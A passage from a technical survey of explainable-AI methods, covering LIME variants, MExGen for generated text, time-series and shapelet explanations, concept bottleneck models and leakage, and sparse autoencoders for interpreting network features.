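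Objects are easier to name than irregular patches, but they can be too large to be informative. If the whole fish is one region, the explanation for the label "fish" will just be that region. Someone looking for a shortcut the model has learned may need smaller parts, such as the codes on the scanned documents.

Sokol and Flach suggest filling hidden regions more realistically, either with another object or with the background that would probably be behind them. This would avoid black patches in the picture, but it is hard to automate because most superpixels don't contain a complete object. A program can paint water where a fish was, but it is unclear what should replace half a fin and some of the water next to it. Realistic filling therefore works best with object-level regions.

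Kleinlein and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They blurred regions, added noise or changed the contrast, as often happens in real photographs, rather than painting over them. They then compared the explanations of clear and distorted versions of the same pictures. When the alteration matched the distortion, such as blurring regions to explain a blurred picture, the explanations were at least as similar as under standard LIME. This held with LIME's usual measure of closeness, but did not seem to hold when they measured closeness by how similar the images look to people.

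Realistic alterations may also leave too much information in place. A husky still looks like a husky when it is slightly blurred or reduced to average colors. The more thoroughly a fill removes a region's content, the stranger the picture usually becomes, and no fill completely avoids this conflict. Painting in a plausible background comes closest, but a second model has to generate it, so the explanation depends partly on that model.

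A third option is to replace the linear surrogate. *LIMEtree* (2020), also by Sokol and Flach, uses a decision tree instead. For "not bad", the tree could split first on whether "not" is present and then on whether "bad" is. Its four leaves would give the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 exactly, so the reader could see that "bad" has opposite effects with and without "not".

The same tree can also predict several classes at once. LIME explains each class separately, so a reader who wants to know why a network chose "husky" over "wolf" has to combine two explanations that may conflict. A tree that predicts both classes uses the same questions to reach both probabilities.

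The disadvantage is that the tree can become large. In the worst case it needs a leaf for every possible mask, so a picture with eleven regions could require 2,048 leaves. If we limit the tree's depth to keep it readable, it loses some interactions but can keep the most important ones.

### Explaining text that a language model writes

LIME explains a numerical output, such as a classifier's probability of "fish", but a language model that summarizes a news article outputs text. The input may also be thousands of words long, so scores for single words take a lot of computation and are tiring to read.

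Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* with a method called MExGen. It can treat words, phrases, sentences, paragraphs or whole documents as the parts of the input. If a model answers a question using five retrieved documents, for example, the first explanation can have just five parts. MExGen then divides only the most important parts into smaller units. The final explanation might contain scores for the phrases in two sentences and a single score for each of the others.

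Users can exclude parts that don't interest them, such as punctuation or the fixed wording of a prompt. They can also keep the question fixed and explain only how the answer depends on the documents.

To turn generated text into a number, MExGen uses what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, the method keeps the original output and measures how likely the model would be to write it again after part of the input is gone:

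S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered input, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the ℓ tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original output. Each term is the log probability of one token, given the altered input and the tokens before it.

Suppose the original answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. After we delete a sentence from the article, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, and S falls from −0.16 to −0.71, a drop of 0.55. If deleting another sentence leaves S almost unchanged, that sentence was probably less important for the answer.

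Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. For those models, MExGen generates a new output for each altered input and measures how similar that output is to the original output. It can compare the two texts' embeddings, for example, or use another model to check whether one text implies the other. This works with any model that returns text, but the scores also depend on the similarity measure. For example, a measure may rate two summaries as very similar when they differ only in the word "not" and have opposite meanings.

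MExGen's version of LIME also needs far fewer queries. The original LIME uses thousands of samples regardless of input length. MExGen limits the queries to a multiple of the number of parts, so with a multiple of ten, an article with 40 sentences takes 400 queries. MExGen also hides only a few parts at a time, so the altered articles stay close to the original.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on summaries of news articles and on answers to questions about short passages. They removed the parts that each explanation ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the score of the original output fell. The table compares MExGen's version of LIME with deleting one part at a time and with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's standard method for text. Higher numbers are better.

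| Task and model | MExGen's LIME | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's LIME did best in every row, but sometimes only slightly better than the simplest alternative, which is to delete one sentence at a time. That method has a known weakness when two sentences contain the same fact, because deleting either one changes nothing and both appear unimportant. Perhaps such repetition was uncommon in these articles, or had little effect on the outputs. All three models are small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

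The automatic tests and people's judgments differed on the choice of scalarizer. In the tests on short summaries, explanations based on the model's own probabilities did well whichever measure the researchers used to evaluate them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 people who worked with language models at a technology company which explanations better showed how a model had produced a summary. Significantly more of them chose the explanations based on text similarity, which don't use the model's probabilities.

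The researchers take this as a sign that, in some cases, nothing may be lost by having access only to a model's text. But the participants could judge only how convincing the explanations looked, because they could not see how the model had written the summary. They also showed no significant preference between explanations that used whole sentences and those that divided some sentences into phrases. Using whole sentences may work well for summaries of this kind, since it requires fewer queries and sentences are already easy to read.

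## Deriving readable features for time series and other sequences

Dividing an input into parts works for images and text because people can recognize the parts. This can fail for a signal, because the pattern that matters may extend across the whole recording. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, illustrate this with two classes of smooth wave that differ only in frequency, with about one cycle per second in the first class and about four in the second.

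If each recording starts at a random point in the cycle, the value at any one time step carries no information about the class. An ordinary decision tree therefore has no good first split, as with parity. Adding the number of zero crossings per second as a feature solves the problem. A wave that oscillates once a second crosses zero twice a second, and one that oscillates four times a second crosses it eight times, so the tree can separate them with a single split at five crossings per second.

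Kechris and colleagues built a small neural network for this task by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its filters lets slow oscillations through and the other lets fast ones through. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients, a method that fades the input in from a blank signal and tracks how the output responds:

importance of feature i = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂zᵢ on the way from ẑ to z

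Here z is the input, ẑ is the blank signal and f is the model's output. With time steps as features, the explanation highlighted points at regular intervals, and it was hard to tell why they mattered. With frequencies as features, the explanation assigned all the importance to the frequency of the wave.

The network received the same time steps in both cases. For the second explanation, the researchers rewrote the signal as a sum of sine waves and measured how the output depended on the strength of each wave.

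They also explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one recording, the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the important frequencies were the heart rate and its double. In another, the estimate was off by almost 27 beats per minute, and the important frequencies were unrelated to the heart. A list of important time steps could hardly have shown this difference.

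Deleting the most important 3% of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the most important 3% of time steps. This comparison favors frequencies because each one spans the whole recording, whereas a time step is a single reading. Kechris and colleagues warn that someone has to choose the type of feature in advance, and that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking but misleading explanation.

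### What different features can express

Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) say in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* that people need more help with signals than with photographs or text, because they usually can't understand a plotted signal at first sight. The table lists the main kinds of derived features.

| Feature | Example | What it can express | What it misses |
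|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistic | Average, spread | Overall level and variability | When things happened |
| Fixed window | Readings 51 to 100 | Roughly when something happened | Patterns that cross a boundary |
| Segment | A rise, a plateau, one part of a heartbeat | Events with a clear start and end | Rhythms that run through the recording |
| Frequency band | 3 to 5 oscillations a second | Rhythm and speed | When the rhythm occurred |
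| Shapelet | A dip followed by a sharp peak | Whether a short pattern occurs anywhere | Where it occurs, and in what order with others |

The choice of feature within each row also matters. The number of zero crossings separates the two classes of wave, but the average and standard deviation do not, because they are the same for both classes over complete cycles.

Fixed windows are easy to produce but may cut a pattern in half or combine two unrelated ones. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) also found that explanations can be inconsistent between overlapping windows of a series.

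Segments avoid some of these problems because their boundaries depend on the signal. PELT, a common algorithm, chooses the boundaries that minimize

total variation within the segments + β × number of boundaries

A higher β gives fewer, longer segments. In some fields, experts already have names for the segments. Cardiologists divide a heartbeat into the P-wave, the QRS complex (a sharp spike when the heart's main chambers activate) and the T-wave. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a heartbeat with two readings of the same height in different regions. A cardiologist would interpret the two readings differently, but would learn little from hearing that "sample 137" was important.

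### How shapelets work

A shapelet is a short pattern whose presence helps to tell classes apart. To check for it, a program slides the pattern along the series and compares it with every stretch of the same length. The shapelet distance is the smallest difference it finds:

d = minimum over i of dist(xᵢ … xᵢ₊L₋₁, s)

where s is the pattern, L its length and dist usually the ordinary Euclidean distance. Take the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 and the pattern 1, 3, 1:

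| Stretch | Difference from 1, 3, 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | −1, −3, 0 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| 0, 1, 3 | −1, −2, 2 | √9 = 3 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2, −2, −1 | √9 = 3 |

The shapelet distance is 0 because the third stretch matches exactly. If the peak comes one step later, the series is 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, and the shapelet distance is still 0. But four of the six values have changed, so a tree that tests whether the fourth value is above 2 would give a different result.

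The distance can therefore serve as a column with a stable meaning, like "contains TATA anywhere" for DNA. A classifier can use several such columns, one for each pattern.

Height can still cause problems. The series 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0 has a peak of the same shape but twice as high, and its distance is √11, or about 3.32, the same as for a series of zeros. We could rescale each stretch before comparing it, but then the feature would no longer distinguish a large peak from a small one.

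The distances also omit the order and spacing of patterns. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested this on series with two peaks. In one dataset, the class depended on whether an upward peak came before or after a downward one. In the other, it depended on whether the peaks were 20 or 50 steps apart. When their patterns were as long as one peak, four methods that use shapelet distances were right only 50% to 55% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

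Longer patterns that span both peaks can solve these tasks perfectly, but a reader can't tell which part of the pattern matters, since most of it may be background between the peaks.

### Replacing part of a series

Methods such as LIME hide parts of an input, but most time-series models can't process a series with gaps. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) divides a series into slices and replaces each hidden slice with the corresponding slice of another series. It then uses SHAP to estimate how much each slice contributed to the model's prediction. It can also filter out frequency bands or change the mean and standard deviation of the whole series.

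They propose six replacements for a slice. One is all zeros. Two use averages from a reference set of series, taken either at each time step or across all steps, and two more add random noise around those averages. The sixth is a real series from the reference set.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. A monitor records heart rates of 70, 70, 90, 90, 70 and 70, and a model's score is the largest jump between neighboring readings, here 20. We hide the middle two readings and attribute the drop in the score to them. The last row replaces them with values on a straight line between the readings on either side, a method that came later.

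| Replacement | New series | Score | Importance of the middle slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 70, 70, 0, 0, 70, 70 | 70 | −50 |
| An average of 75 | 70, 70, 75, 75, 70, 70 | 5 | 15 |
| Noise | 70, 70, 65, 85, 70, 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Another patient's readings | 70, 70, 72, 71, 70, 70 | 2 | 18 |
| Straight line | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0 | 20 |

The middle slice greatly lowers the score, has no effect on it or accounts for all of it, depending on what replaces it. Replacing it with zeros works worst here because this creates a much larger jump than the one it removes.

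Real readings look natural, but they make the explanation a comparison with one particular series. If the other patient's heart rate had also risen to 90 at that moment, the slice would have had no importance. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average the results over several real series from each class. If the reference series differ greatly, the results may still vary between runs, and averages or noise are safer replacements.

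As with the regions of an image, slices can be too large to be informative or too numerous for reliable results.

Explanations based on time slices can also mislead if the model uses frequencies. Removing a spike changes the frequencies in the signal, so the spike may look important even if the model doesn't detect spikes. In a comparison of eight classifiers, one used only frequencies and another used only intervals of time. Their importance scores for time slices had a median correlation of 0.56, among the highest of any pair. Someone who saw only these explanations might have concluded that the two classifiers worked similarly.

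GRAIL generates a plausible version of a hidden region instead of using a fixed replacement, so an altered heartbeat signal should still look like a heartbeat. GRAIL can also include details such as the patient's age and sex in the same explanation, so a doctor can compare their influence with that of the QRS complex.

GRAIL's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the test hides information. On synthetic data, the score was 0.872 when the test used generated replacements, as GRAIL does, but −0.184 when it used a neutral replacement. On 100 real heartbeats, the scores were 0.828 and 0.374. A score may be high partly because the test and GRAIL hide regions in the same way.

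### ShapeX and INSHAPE

ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, introduced, explains an existing classifier. It works in four steps:

1. **Learn a few patterns.** Training rewards patterns that help to predict the class, closely match parts of real series and differ from each other.
2. **Find them in the series.** ShapeX slides each pattern along the series and marks the stretches that match it well.
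3. **Hide the matching stretches.** It replaces them with a straight line between their endpoints, which avoids sudden jumps.
4. **Measure the effect.** It calculates a Shapley value for each stretch from the changes in the classifier's output.

Huang and colleagues first tested ShapeX on four synthetic datasets where they knew which pattern determined the class. Each explanation's score combines how much of it falls on the right time steps with how many of those steps it covers, and a perfect score is 1. On one dataset, where the pattern was taller than the rest of the signal, ShapeX scored 0.81 and the next best method, TimeX++, scored 0.64. On a similar dataset where the pattern was no taller than its surroundings, ShapeX scored 0.64 and TimeX++ scored 0.37. TimeX++ may have been detecting unusually high readings more than the pattern itself.

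On real heartbeats, ShapeX scored 0.72 and TimeX++ scored 0.66. The correct answer in this test was the QRS complex, which doctors consider important for diagnosing irregular heartbeats. The classifier may have relied partly on something else, so the score measures agreement with doctors as well as faithfulness to the classifier.

Learning suitable patterns contributed much more to this result than the straight line did. Replacing the line with zeros lowered the score by only about 0.01, while removing the requirement that patterns differ from each other lowered it to 0.37.

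The researchers also ran ShapeX on 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. They replaced the time steps that each method ranked as least important and checked how well the classifier still worked. ShapeX did best on average at every level of replacement. They call its explanations causal, but this refers to how a stretch of the series affects the classifier's output, not to what caused a patient's disease.

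INSHAPE is a classifier that produces its own explanations. It divides a series into segments with PELT. One neural network then selects the segments to keep, and a second predicts the class from those segments alone, with the rest of the series set to zero. Lee and colleagues train the two networks together, with a penalty for keeping too much of the series.

A reader therefore knows which readings reached the second network but not how it combined them, because that network is still a black box. The selection itself could also pass on information, since the second network can detect where the gaps are.

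Across 128 UCR datasets, INSHAPE's average accuracy was 84.1%. Another method, SoftShape, reached 78.2% when Lee and colleagues restricted it to its most important segments, and 84.0% when it could use the whole series. INSHAPE therefore matched a less transparent method while using an average of 2.4 segments, which covered about half of each series. On 30 datasets with several signals per example, its accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 72.8% for the best alternative.

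Like superpixels, these segments belong to one input and have no stable meaning elsewhere. To find patterns that many series share, Lee and colleagues grouped similar segments and took the typical shape of each group as a pattern. When they replaced each segment with the nearest pattern, average accuracy on 18 datasets fell from 86.8% to 81.5%. The shared patterns are easier to compare between recordings, but they lose some of the detail the classifier used.

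To check whether INSHAPE's patterns made medical sense, Lee and colleagues used ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats in five classes, including normal beats and several kinds of early beat. They aligned beats from the original database by their highest point and marked the interval of the QRS complex. INSHAPE's shared patterns consistently fell within or near this interval.

This is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues judged the match by eye and did not score it. INSHAPE's segments also cover about half of a series on average, so some overlap with the most prominent part of a heartbeat would not be surprising.

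### Event sequences

A customer's transaction history is also a sequence, but its events occur at irregular times and each has several fields, such as an amount, a merchant and a country. If a model flags the latest payment as fraud, an analyst may want to know which earlier events contributed. With 500 transactions, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose which ones to hide, and most events probably matter little.

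One solution is to keep recent events separate and treat all the older ones as a single feature. With ten recent events and one group for the other 490, there are only 2,048 possible masks. A program can choose where to split the history by hiding everything before a certain event and moving that point back until hiding the older events hardly changes the prediction. Suppose the full history gives a fraud score of 0.90, the last three transactions alone give 0.70, and the last ten give 0.89. The older 490 then account for only about 0.01 of the score.

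A small total doesn't prove that every old event is unimportant, since two could have large effects that cancel out. An old event can also matter in combination with a recent one. For example, a payment from Portugal may look normal only because the customer made a similar payment there a year ago. If the group turns out to matter, the program can divide it further, perhaps by month.

As with signals, the analyst has to choose what replaces a hidden event. Menadjiev and colleagues criticize methods that use fixed replacements, including TimeSHAP (Bento and others, 2021). Deleting the event instead would change the number of transactions and the time between them, which a fraud model may also use.

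Derived columns can avoid some of these difficulties. Columns such as "number of payments in the past hour" and "first payment in this country" mean the same thing for every customer, however long the history. But someone has to think of the right columns in advance.

### Testing explanations when the cause is known

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues generated 70 synthetic datasets in which they knew where the useful information was. Each example had 50 features at 50 time steps. They raised some of these values in one class and lowered them in the other, then trained several kinds of neural network. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

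Most combinations of network and explanation method failed to find the informative values reliably. Many found the right time steps but marked nearly all the features at those steps as important. For LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, the rankings were not clearly better than random ones. An explanation that misses some informative values isn't necessarily wrong, because the network may not need them all, but highlighting values that contain no information is harder to justify.

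The results improved substantially when Ismail and colleagues first scored each time step as a whole and then scored features only within the important steps.

Such tests are difficult with real data because nobody has marked the correct answer. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) tests its method against known answers on three synthetic datasets, but on real datasets it has to hide parts of the series and see how the prediction changes.

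In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) removed part of a series without inventing a replacement. They started with computer-generated pictures of birds and traced each outline, recording its distance from the center at every step to produce a series of up to 1,251 readings. To measure the importance of the wings, they removed the wings from the picture, traced the new outline and recorded how much the classifier's output changed.

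They then compared these measured importances with explanations from five methods. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. The ranking score measures how well a method separates important time steps from unimportant ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Similarity | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, which hides random stretches | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
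| T-SHAP with sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP with regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP on single time steps | 0.007 | 0.500 |

The classifier scored only 0.63 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this doesn't invalidate the test, because an explanation should describe what a model does even when the model is wrong. Still, the ranking might be different for a more accurate classifier.

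They suggest that KernelSHAP did so badly because it treated every time step as a separate feature. This can't be the whole reason, since LIME did the same in this test and came second. KernelSHAP also had to estimate more than a thousand importances using a small set of typical series as replacements, which may have hurt it more. The two versions of T-SHAP used longer stretches as features but ranked the time steps no better than chance.

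## Concepts and internal network features as units of explanation

A superpixel or a stretch of a heartbeat shows which part of the input a model relied on, but not which property of that part mattered. An explanation such as "the bird has a crest" needs features that stand for properties. Researchers can choose these properties in advance and train a network to use them, or they can look for patterns in an existing network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) and name the patterns afterwards.

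### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is a photograph, g is a neural network that gives each concept a score, and f is usually a linear model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colors and beak shapes, whereas people in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted at most 32.

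Suppose a model of this kind has to distinguish a northern cardinal from a summer tanager. The males of both species are red, but only the cardinal has a crest. The final step might be

cardinal = 2 × red + 3 × crest

tanager = 3 × red − 2 × crest

If leaves partly hide the crest, the network might score "red" at 0.9 and "crest" at 0.1. The cardinal then gets 2.1 and the tanager 2.5, so the model chooses the tanager. A birdwatcher who can make out the crest can change its score to 1, which gives the cardinal 4.8 and the tanager 0.7. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. LIME doesn't allow this kind of correction, because its surrogate is separate from the model.

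Koh and colleagues trained the two steps separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimizes

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where a small λ lets the network adjust the concept scores to improve the answer. The separately and sequentially trained models got about 24% of the birds wrong and the joint model 20%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. All three got only about 3% of the concepts wrong. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, the joint and sequential models were slightly more accurate than the standard network.

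### Leakage

These explanations are reliable only if the score for "crest" contains information about the crest and nothing else. A concept leaks if its score contains extra information that helps predict the answer.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated this with a rule whose answer is yes if concept 1 or concept 2 is present. To see how it can happen, suppose a network gives concept 1 these scores:

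| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | either | yes | 0.9 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |

If we count scores above 0.5 as "present", the network is always right about concept 1. But the score also determines the answer, so the final step doesn't need concept 2. Someone who saw the 0.4 would probably take it as weak evidence for concept 1. If they corrected it to 0, they would erase the information about concept 2 and might make a right answer wrong.

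Parisini and colleagues describe how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumor grade, which reflects how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. During training, the network may therefore encode signs of spread in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

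They measure the leakage of a concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The formula compares the predicted score ĉ with the true concept c. In the table, if each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the true value of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure does the same for information that one concept's score contains about another concept.

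A different test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the images. A model retrained on these labels should do badly, and if it still predicts well, the information must have come from elsewhere. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in such tests for Label-free CBM, a popular method that doesn't need people to label concepts.

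The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three such models with three that use graded scores or more complex representations. The yes-or-no models hardly leaked, but some were much less accurate:

| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
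| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy, so most of the graded models' accuracy must come from information that those labels don't contain.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the ECBM model scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Its score was low because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

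*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage need not harm interpretability when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is reasonable if the aim is an accurate model that responds sensibly to corrections, but someone who reads the concept scores as the full reason for a prediction will still be misled.

### How much can the bird concepts explain?

On the bird images, models with yes-or-no concepts matched the standard network without measurable leakage. The way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels makes this result less reassuring. The original annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even in a photograph that showed only its head.

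A network can therefore get all 112 concepts right by recognizing the species and inferring its typical properties. Its concept predictions would then be derived from the species prediction rather than explain it. The leakage score can't detect this because it treats the species-level labels as the truth.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph and found that the two agreed only about 82% of the time. A model that reported only what was visible would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82%, so the usual figure of about 95% is suspicious. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the annotators' concepts for individual photographs identified 37.5% of the birds.

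That figure is not a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels leave out details such as the exact shade of a wing. Still, the figure is about half of what concept bottleneck models usually achieve.

To find out where the rest came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then measured how well a linear model could identify the species from the scores:

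| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the information about the species came from outside the small patches. Some of that information was probably legitimate, because the concepts also became harder to recognize and a patch of nine pixels can't show the shape of a wing.

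Even with small patches, the network could rely on the wrong part of the image. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence was near the correct body part for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The network often used the head to predict properties of the body, wings and tail, presumably because the head is a good clue to the species. Training on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

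Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, but it lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

### Concepts proposed by language models

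Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent models get their concepts from a language model, which lists typical properties of each class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses an object detector to mark which of these properties appear in each training image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained on images and text to estimate how well each concept matches a picture. The table gives the accuracy of four models on birds and on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

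| Model | Birds | ImageNet | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 74.3% | 72.0% | Tapli and colleagues |
| LaBo | 81.0% | 84.0% | Tapli and colleagues |
| CBM-Suite | 86.7% | 81.6% | Tapli and colleagues |
| MM-CBM | 75.0% | 81.9% | Shi and colleagues |

The models use different image networks, so the table does not rank them fairly. It is fairer to compare MM-CBM with a linear classifier that uses the same network without concepts. That classifier scored 84.5% on birds and 83.9% on ImageNet. MM-CBM scored two percentage points lower on ImageNet and nearly ten lower on birds, where species differ in details that a general list of concepts may omit.

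Accuracy is also lower when explanations must be short. With five concepts per prediction and a smaller image network, MM-CBM reached 70.5% on ImageNet and 58.8% on birds. LaBo reached only 24.3% on ImageNet under this limit.

High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts' meanings matter. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with terms from Roman law, and some models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy can stay high because, when the concept scores are a linear function of the network's activations (C·z) and the answer is a linear function of those scores (F·C·z), the two steps form a single linear classifier. With enough concepts, training can choose F to produce nearly any such classifier, whatever the rows of C are supposed to mean.

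Tapli and colleagues therefore add a nonlinear step before the concept scores. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings then lowers accuracy by roughly 25 points, from about 85%. This is an improvement, but the model still reaches around 60% accuracy with random strings.

Shi and colleagues also tested the concepts by intervention. When they increased the scores of concepts that the labels marked as present, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet and to 53.5% on birds, so the names of the concepts affect the model's predictions. However, for the training images, the detector searched only for concepts associated with the correct class. If Shi and colleagues labeled the test images in the same way, the corrections partly revealed the correct class.

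*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with a caption that a model writes for each image. The classifier receives only this caption. The paper correctly describes the method as free of leakage by construction, because no hidden numbers reach the classifier. But if the captioning model recognizes a cardinal and writes "cardinal", the explanation is no more informative than the label.

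Even a good concept explanation has to help people more than the answer alone. In one experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people distinguished two species of sparrow correctly 73% of the time without help and 82% when they saw only the model's predicted label.

Candidate concepts can also come from inside a network. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a large pool of automatically extracted features and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the bottleneck's current mistakes. It needs fewer concepts than other methods that don't use human labels, and is nearly as accurate as an unrestricted model.

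### Why single neurons are hard to name

Many neurons in a network respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as features even though they are the obvious place to look. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image network responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The activity of such a neuron means different things in different inputs, just as the word "interest" means different things in different sentences.

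A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. Only a limited number of directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can fit if they overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

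A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is. Training chooses the directions dᵢ, the weights eᵢ and the constants aᵢ and b to minimize the average of

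‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so a larger λ gives shorter explanations and usually larger errors.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) |
| Citation | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Web request | (−0.5, −0.87) |

All three affect the first neuron, so it has no single meaning. Now the activations are (2, 0). If the autoencoder multiplies them by each direction, it gets 2, −1 and −1. It replaces the negative numbers with zero, leaving only "Korean text", with a strength of 2. The reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1, the total penalty is 0.2.

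Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give exactly (2, 0), because the three directions cancel out when we add them in equal amounts. But the penalty would be 0.5, so training favors the explanation with one feature.

The method does less well when features occur together. When a text is in Korean and contains a citation, and both features have a strength of 2, the activations are about (1, 1.73). The autoencoder finds the right two features but gives each a strength of only 1, and the squared error is 1.

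### Millions of features

In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to brain science or transport infrastructure. These features also responded to relevant images, although the researchers had trained the dictionaries only on text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 examples for each of four features. It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the features' labels, but weaker activations were less specific. For example, the transport feature responded weakly to instructions about which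 holes to use in a mechanical part.

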